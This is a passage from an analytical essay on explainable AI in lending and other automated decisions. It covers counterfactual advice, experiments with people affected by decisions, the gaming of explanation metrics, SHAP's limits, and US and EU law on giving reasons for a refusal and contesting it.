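The lender might send whichever counterfactual is closer, but it first needs a common scale for dollars and years. The usual method is to divide each change by how much that feature varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 equivalent to a year in the job and another whose data make it $10,000. On the first lender's scale, the extra $8,000 counts as 1.6 and the extra year as 1, so that lender recommends waiting. On the second's, the $8,000 counts as 0.8, so that lender recommends earning more. Neither scale measures how hard either change would be for the applicant.

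Side effects outside the loan matter too. Someone who plans to change employers to get better health insurance would be foolish to stay because a lender rewards long service. If the letter mentions only income and debt, she may not know that leaving will count against her. A feature can also help an applicant only up to a point. For instance, the model might score people who have spent two to four years in a job higher than those who have spent five. A lender that charges different interest rates also has to decide which rate its advice should lead to, and it could choose the one that earns it the most. Pamuk worries that whoever selects a counterfactual can steer people's lives, and here the selector is a business with its own interests.

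Looking for the easiest change also leaves out race, and anything else that nobody can change, even when the decision depended on it. The applicant may then believe that she was refused for something under her control. Barocas and colleagues observe that a person considering whether to contest a decision may most need to hear about the features that nobody can change.

A lender could tailor its advice to each applicant, but to do this well it would have to learn about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. It could instead offer a wide range of counterfactuals and let applicants choose, but this might reveal the model it wanted to keep secret.

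Experiments can reduce some of this uncertainty. The lender could send applicants different letters at random and see who later gets a loan. Suppose one applicant in five cares for a relative and can't work longer hours. "Earn more" leads to a loan for 30% of the other applicants and 5% of the carers, while "stay in your job" leads to a loan for 20% of both groups. Overall, 25% of applicants told to earn more get a loan, compared with 20% of those told to stay in their job. The experiment can't settle whether the lender should prefer the advice to earn more, because that depends on whether its effect on carers is fair.

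### Whose answers the experiments record

Many experiments leave out the people a decision affects. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) call the people who use a model "operators" and the people its decisions affect "subjects". Haag's meta-analysis covers only operators.

Research on perceived fairness comes closer to the subject's concerns. But *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that these studies relied mainly on participants' ratings of how fair the process, features or outcome seemed. Only a few used an objective measure, such as whether people followed a model's unfair recommendations.

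*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants, randomly assigned to one of two conditions, applied for simulated loans. They could try to improve their credit level, and the lending decisions changed the account balance that determined their bonus. Flowcharts with short texts showed them how the model decided. At the end, they rated the model's fairness and could explain their rating in their own words. The median participant spent 27 minutes on the experiment and earned $4.30, of which $2 was guaranteed. A refusal therefore cost them money, as a refusal in a story would not, though much less than a real one would.

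Ratings can be a poor guide to actual fairness because people can judge only what they see. Suppose one bank uses the original one-line rule, which favours people in postcode A, and a second bank has removed that preference by dropping the postcode. Both write to the same refused applicant that her income was too low and she had missed payments, so she has no reason to rate either bank as fairer. The first bank's rating would probably fall if it admitted using the postcode, so a bank that chose its letters by perceived fairness would have a reason to hide this, as would a bank that chose them by popularity.

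A better experiment would vary the model as well as the letter. Some participants would deal with the bank that uses postcodes and others with the bank that doesn't. Half of each group would get the letter above, and the other half would get their bank's full rule. If the full rule helps people judge fairness, it should widen the gap between the two banks' ratings. A letter that raised both ratings equally would only make lending look fairer. The researchers would still have to decide beforehand which bank is less fair.

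Researchers can also ask people what they would do with an explanation instead of collecting ratings. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for about 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen and talked through what they would do. The researchers sorted the answers into 60 kinds of action and 12 kinds of information that participants would rely on.

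The researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, such as trusting the system more, recognising other options or checking its output against other knowledge, compared with 200 actions within the software and 270 in the outside world, such as phoning a pharmacist. An evaluation that recorded only clicks would have missed most of what participants said they would do. But counting "I would trust the application more" as an action stretches the word, and the statement doesn't show that the trust would be deserved.

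Attributions and counterfactuals normally supply only two of the 12 kinds of information participants wanted: the variables behind an output and what would happen with different inputs. Participants also wanted research papers and professional guidelines, the qualifications of the people who built the system, other users' experiences, and a way to get help quickly. The kind they mentioned most was cross-references to sources they already trusted.

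The interviews were with small groups of people who described what they would do, so the counts don't predict behaviour at work. They also included no patients or students. A patient who was refused treatment might want to know how to appeal, a question that a doctor choosing a dose has no reason to ask.

### How a score becomes a definition

Critics of the empirical turn, the field's move towards judging explanations by measured performance, think it changes what people mean by a good explanation. A researcher begins with an aim such as faithfulness and picks a score that seems to track it. Others compare their methods on that score and then design new methods to raise it. Eventually, researchers use "more faithful" to mean only that a method scores higher.

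*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law to the scoring of explanations. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A score may track quality well in the systems on which researchers first checked it, but it may no longer do so once developers build systems to raise the score.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that, on some benchmarks for explaining language models, simple methods could reach much better and sometimes near-optimal scores without producing explanations that anyone would reasonably call more faithful. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches directly for the explanation that scores best on a given metric. The explanations it found also did well on most of the other metrics, which suggests that the search had not merely exploited a quirk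 of the first. But on one of those other metrics a random explanation did best, which is a reason to doubt that metric.

The more serious loss may be of aims that have no score. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. She could be asking any of five things:

- which of her features caused the rejection;
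- which of them correlated with it;
- what statistical assumptions and goals shaped the algorithm's training;
- what part the training data played;
- which facts about her the company turned into numbers at all.

Kasirzadeh argues that most explanation methods address only causes and correlations among features. In her example, a company defines a good employee as one who stays a long time, because replacing staff is expensive. An attribution could be perfectly faithful to the resulting model and score highest on every benchmark without prompting anyone to ask whether it is fair to hire people for how long they are likely to stay. Gillis and Simons would ask the company that question directly, but benchmarks don't score the answer.

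Public ratings can also narrow the idea of a good explanation. *"Good" XAI Design*, a study with 87 end-users, found that they valued comprehensibility most, and that contrastive explanations, which researchers often recommend, might have negative effects overall. If a bank defined quality as comprehensibility, it could write a letter that everyone understood but that gave no reasons for its decision.

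None of this is inevitable, since Doshi-Velez and Kim already wanted experiments with people to support every formal score. The scores also replaced the designer's intuition, which was worse.

### Turning any aim into an outcome

Defenders of measurement can reply that critics have found bad measurements, and that the remedy is better ones. Researchers should count the outcomes that explanations are meant to help people achieve, such as successful challenges to decisions or approved loans.

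Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, strongly support this reply. Attribution methods are often valued for their mathematical properties. SHAP has two such properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the adding-up condition in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, and linearity means that a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the share it would have alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, a method with both properties can't guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a feature would help the applicant.

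Two models can produce the same SHAP attribution but support opposite advice, even when they have only one feature. Suppose two lending models use only an applicant's years in her job. Both give an applicant with four years a score of 0.6, against an average of 0.4, so completeness requires SHAP to attribute +0.2 to that feature in both cases. A fifth year would raise her score to 0.7 under the first model but lower it to 0.3 under the second, so she should stay in her job only under the first.

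Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task concretely. Running the model many times on altered inputs is then often better than computing an attribution. For this applicant, the lender need only enter "five years" and read the score. The theorem therefore shows that elegant properties can't replace a test, and that a clear aim can make it easy to choose a method.

Experiments can help answer questions about rights and duties. If a bank says that its letters help people correct mistakes, an experiment with planted errors can test the claim. If the letters fail, the bank's good intentions don't justify them.

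Counting successful challenges works less well when people disagree about which challenges should succeed. Everyone can agree that a wrong entry in a file is a mistake. But suppose the bank's letter reveals the postcode rule, hundreds of applicants object, and the bank rejects every objection. The letter has failed by this measure. The bank could raise the count by accepting groundless challenges, or keep it at zero by ignoring sound ones. To count only the challenges that deserve to succeed, researchers must first decide whether postcode is an acceptable ground for refusing a loan, which is what the applicants and the bank disagree about.

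Measured results also can't capture everything that Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. Suppose a bank correctly refuses an applicant a loan, on good grounds, and she has no realistic prospect of qualifying. No explanation will get her a loan or a successful appeal, so by those measures a full explanation is no better for her than none. Vredenburgh would presumably say that the bank still owes her its reasons. Researchers could test whether she understands them, but they would then be testing whether the bank has met a standard that somebody adopted for reasons other than measured results.

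The defender might finally suggest asking people which outcomes they care about most. This would be better than leaving the choice to the bank, and it might reveal aims nobody had thought of. But it would not settle what the bank should do for a minority such as the carers, whom the other applicants could easily outvote.

Normative standards alone don't settle the choice either. Shanklin and colleagues examine an American bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons to list in a refusal notice. The procedure ranks possible lists by the average Baseline Shapley share of their reasons. They find that the form and purpose of these notices justify some of the procedure's technical choices and leave others open. If two lists meet the standard, there may be no moral reason to prefer one, and the bank could sensibly send the one that applicants understand better in a test.

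## What the law asks for, and whether explanations let people challenge decisions

A US statute requires banks to tell applicants why they were refused a loan. Legal duties like this settle some questions that measurement leaves open, such as whether a bank may omit a true reason because readers dislike it. They also raise the factual question of whether explanations help people find mistakes and get them corrected, since an explanation can satisfy the law without doing either.

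### Specific reasons for a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank must give its principal reasons, and it can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the bank considered. American law therefore requires a kind of faithfulness, and a bank couldn't defend a false reason by showing that applicants liked it.

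The law requires little more. The bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the time was too short. If it uses a credit score, it may choose its reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly qualified, or with the average for all applicants. These are feature attributions with different reference points. They can produce different reasons, and the bank may give either. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 10 for time in her job. People who narrowly qualified average 20 and 15, so her main reason is income. If all applicants average 14 and 18, comparing her with them makes time in her job the main reason.

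In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. It said that an opaque model doesn't excuse a bank from giving specific reasons, and that a bank can't choose the closest item on a standard checklist if that item misdescribes the actual reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The Act and the regulation remained, so banks must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but without the Bureau's guidance on opaque models.

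Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care as well as loans. The 2024 text required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how far the AI system contributed to it. It also let people correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado has since re-enacted the law in a new form, due to take effect in January 2027.

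### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the organisation must let the person obtain human review, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble, so scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to one.

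Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made the law clearer. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 concerned credit agencies that calculate a score and leave the lender to act on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But the judgment didn't settle how much the agency has to tell people.

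In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had found her credit standing insufficient. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Another court, in Vienna, then asked the CJEU what information the company had to give her.

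In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company thinks the information contains a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

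The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. This standard comes closer than the American rules to requiring a test of the explanation's effect on people, but a judge applies it by reading the explanation. Nobody has to show by experiment that people who receive such explanations understand them or challenge decisions successfully.

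The judgment also requires more than some national courts had. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an appeals court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of each factor's weight across all decisions. Such weights may mislead an individual, since income might carry half the weight overall even though credit history decided her case.

### The AI Act and the credit directive

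Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it contains no test of whether the explanation works. The right applies when a decision is based on certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

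It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July have moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, so its own date appears not to have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and if the rules that define them don't yet apply, people may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

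Górski argues that Article 86 won't govern credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. He thinks the relevant provision is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, whose new rules countries must apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed them, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. It applies even if automated processing was only one part of the assessment, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal.

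### Four levels of contestability

An applicant can receive everything these laws require and still have no good ground for overturning the refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what else she would need. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. An applicant who contests the refusal thinks it was wrong, while one who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and tries to change her circumstances to get a better result.

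They define "wrong" by the bank's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay ($y=1$), but it can't observe this in advance. The best it can do with features $x$ is to lend whenever the true probability of repayment, $p(x)$, is above some threshold $\tau$. In practice it has a model's estimate $\hat p$ and a file $\tilde x$ that may contain errors, so it lends whenever $\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$. Its decision can therefore go wrong in several ways:

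| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features warranted a loan | Errors in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual, or a rule the model follows, that conflicts with a sound intuition |
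| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign |

"Normative" here refers only to the bank's aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues think evidence at the upper two levels should lead the bank to reverse its decision. They prove that LIME, counterfactuals and anchors (conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer for similar cases) provide evidence only at the lower two levels, even when combined with correct intuitions about lending.

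An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying. The bank wants to lend to everyone above 0.5. Its model doubles any number below 0.5, but above 0.5 its estimates fall back towards 0. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that someone at 0.26 would get an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. She rightly objects that two such similar people should get the same answer, but the mistake is the other person's approval, because the bank should have refused both.

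LIME can reveal even less. For an applicant at 0.6, it would correctly report that a higher number lowers the model's estimate. That relationship makes no sense, and the estimates around 0.6 are indeed wrong, but the model still rightly approves everyone there.

They also found a conflict of this kind in a standard set of 1,000 German loans. A decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan safer. The conflict is a good reason to examine the tree, though it doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid. The tree was right in only 68% of test cases. Since 70% of the loans were good, a bank that approved everyone would have been right more often. An odd explanation can therefore lead to evidence against a whole model, and a bank using a model this inaccurate has no good basis for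 any of its refusals.

The proof also concerns only mistakes about repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, which people can raise with much less evidence. An applicant who learns from a counterfactual that she would have got the loan if she lived in postcode A can object to the use of postcodes, even if people there repay more often.

### When equally good models disagree

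A bank that trains a model makes many choices with no clear right answer, including the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. This is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an applicant should be told how much such models disagree about her.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, and 35 would approve her. If she deserves the loan, the other 65 are wrong about her. If she doesn't, the 35 are wrong. So whichever answer is right, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of misjudging her. In general, if a share $q$ of the models approve her,

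$$\Pr(\text{a random model is wrong about her}) \geq \min(q,\,1-q)$$

The 35% figure measures how unreliable the bank's process is for someone like the refused applicant before anyone knows which model the bank will use. It is not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the mistaken models are the 35 that would have approved her, and the bank used one of the others. The figure still seems a good reason for a human to review her application, because the bank could have used a model that approved her and couldn't justify choosing one over the other.

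The figure also depends on which models the bank trains. A bank that trained only one model would report no disagreement, and small samples of models understate disagreement on average. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the bank to draw the models at random from all the plausible ones, without regard to the applicant's features.

Checking whether models disagree about an applicant can also miss her best objection. Suppose the one-line rule predicts repayment no better than a rule that ignores postcodes and requires a high income and a clean record. The original applicant has none of the three features, so she is refused under both rules, and the bank could truthfully tell her that both models give the same result. But some people in postcode A get loans only because the bank chose the one-line rule, and she has reason to object to that.

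### Errors in the file and facts outside it

Mistakes in the data give applicants a simpler argument. If an applicant can prove that the missed payments in her file belong to someone else, and the model would approve her without them, the bank has to reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. She needs to see her file and find out what the model would decide once the entry is corrected. Ordinary explanations can help, since an applicant who has never missed a payment will know where to look if the bank's letter cites missed payments.

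Other evidence may concern factors the model doesn't use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she could show her teacher earlier drafts or the document's version history. The decision-maker has no model for such evidence, so a person has to judge it, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to a negotiation.

They also offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence contain, on average, no more mistakes. This holds if the bank lends to anyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail if the bank is stricter. Suppose the bank requires a probability above 90%, and everyone in a group has a 92% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 8% of its decisions are mistaken. New evidence divides the group into equal halves with repayment chances of 89% and 95%. The bank refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, so 47% of its decisions are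 mistaken. The bank still benefits, because its threshold implies that a default costs it nine times as much as turning away a good borrower. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims but doesn't always help applicants as a group.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence. The case is strongest for correcting data and submitting new facts, because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires a company to explain the procedure it applied, which does not obviously include models it never used.

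### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) also argues that people need evidence more than explanations. He lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know why the decision went against them, may be unable to check the reasons given, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. The body that hears the appeal may have no clear standards, and a successful appeal may change nothing. He thinks lawmakers and researchers have focused on the first problem and neglected the rest.

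Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who had some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while people who had no access succeeded in 1 of 11. Among those with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. They succeeded in 94% of cases with a detailed explanation, 92% with a partial one and 94% with none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

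These figures only weakly support Stewart's view. As he acknowledges, lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and strong cases may both obtain evidence and succeed. He also coded all the cases himself, and in borderline cases he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Such plaintiffs would be expected to do better anyway. His counts also conflict, with 10 failures without access in one table and 12 in another.

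Some of his classifications are doubtful too. He says the plaintiffs in six lawsuits against online platforms had full access to evidence, and that the suits failed because of Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But in one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the complaint didn't state a valid claim. The ruling wasn't based on Section 230, and the plaintiffs had not reached the stage where they could demand the company's evidence.

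Stewart's proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. He wants anyone who receives an adverse decision to be able to enter altered versions of their case and see how the system responds. The company would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, and could limit each person to about 50 queries to stop people from copying the model. In his invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference, and might be able to, since a recent degree could matter for some jobs.

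This differs from a counterfactual explanation because the applicant chooses what to change. The refused loan applicant could change her postcode in a single query and discover what the bank's letter might have left out. But if the model had thousands of inputs, 50 queries would let her test only the ones she already suspected. A company could also detect the tests and respond using a model that produces better results, as some carmakers did with emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

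At least one job applicant has successfully used this method without any such right. In a case that Stewart cites, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, over software that rejected older applicants. According to the complaint, the company rejected a woman who gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she applied again with a later one and otherwise identical details. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Her experiment was easy to run because anyone could apply online twice, which is rarely true of loans or welfare benefits.

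### Justifying a credit score

Górski thinks the explanation that European consumers are entitled to should justify the decision. Like Babic and colleagues, he compares it to a judge's opinion. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and a bank shouldn't be able to simply say that its scoring system made the decision. He wants the bank to tell the applicant which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant, and how they led to the decision. He thinks formulas and weights are useless to the applicant.

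He argues that technical explanations fail, citing studies in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. These findings may not generalize to borrowers, because lawyers are used to arguments and evidence, while borrowers might find a list of factors easier to follow than a legal argument.

A better reason for his view is that credit law restricts the information lenders may use. Under Article 18(3) of the directive, they must assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it must be necessary and proportionate. A bank that favours postcode A would have to explain how an address meets this standard. A Shapley share of 2/3 for postcode would show that the address mattered, but not whether the bank was allowed to use it.

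The Dun & Bradstreet judgment also makes it harder for the bank to defend a justification that mentions only low income and missed payments, because applicants can ask for the principles the company actually applied. So in Europe a justification can only supplement a faithful account of the decision.

### Checking an explanation against the statute

Where the law spells out who qualifies, a computer may be able to check whether the reason given for a decision is legally valid. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system built to do this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's rules and the agency's explanation into formal logic. A solver, software that looks for contradictions, then tests whether the explanation, the facts and the decision are consistent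 with the rules. If they aren't, it identifies the provisions involved.

In one case, a man in San Diego lost his benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rule. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but left the explanation unchanged, the solver reported a contradiction.

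Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases in this way, each in its original and reversed form, and report that the solver gave the right answer about 98% of the time. It was less accurate at identifying the provisions involved, especially for income. But the test was easy, because anyone would notice that "your income is too high" is a strange reason for granting benefits. They write that their method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers, but they created all the violations they tested by reversing decisions. A harder test would use real notices that judges later found unlawful.

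Even a perfect checker would share the main weakness of justifications, because it would pass a notice that gave a valid reason when the agency had acted for a different one. It would also miss false information in the file unless someone supplied the correct facts. But it could help people whose notices cite the wrong rule, and it works whether a model, a simple program or an official made the decision.

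### Whether affected people can use any of this

None of these four proposals includes an experiment in which people who had been refused used an explanation to find an error or win an appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove theorems, Stewart counts lawsuits, Górski interprets statutes, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla haven't tried their system in an agency. Freiesleben and colleagues also say contestability is under-researched, especially on the technical side.

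Some researchers have studied people in the applicant's position, but mainly by asking for their opinions. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) presented 267 people with loan decisions and varied whether there was an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone could contest a decision successfully.

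Researchers could test whether explanations let people challenge decisions by planting decisive errors in some fictional loan files. One group would get only the letter American law requires, which gives the principal reasons for the decision. A second group would get the letter and the file, and a third would get both and a tool for testing changes. If the first group found few of the errors, that would be strong evidence that reasons alone don't let people challenge decisions. The researchers should also count appeals against correct decisions, because a letter that encouraged everyone to appeal would also expose more errors but leave reviewers less time for each case.
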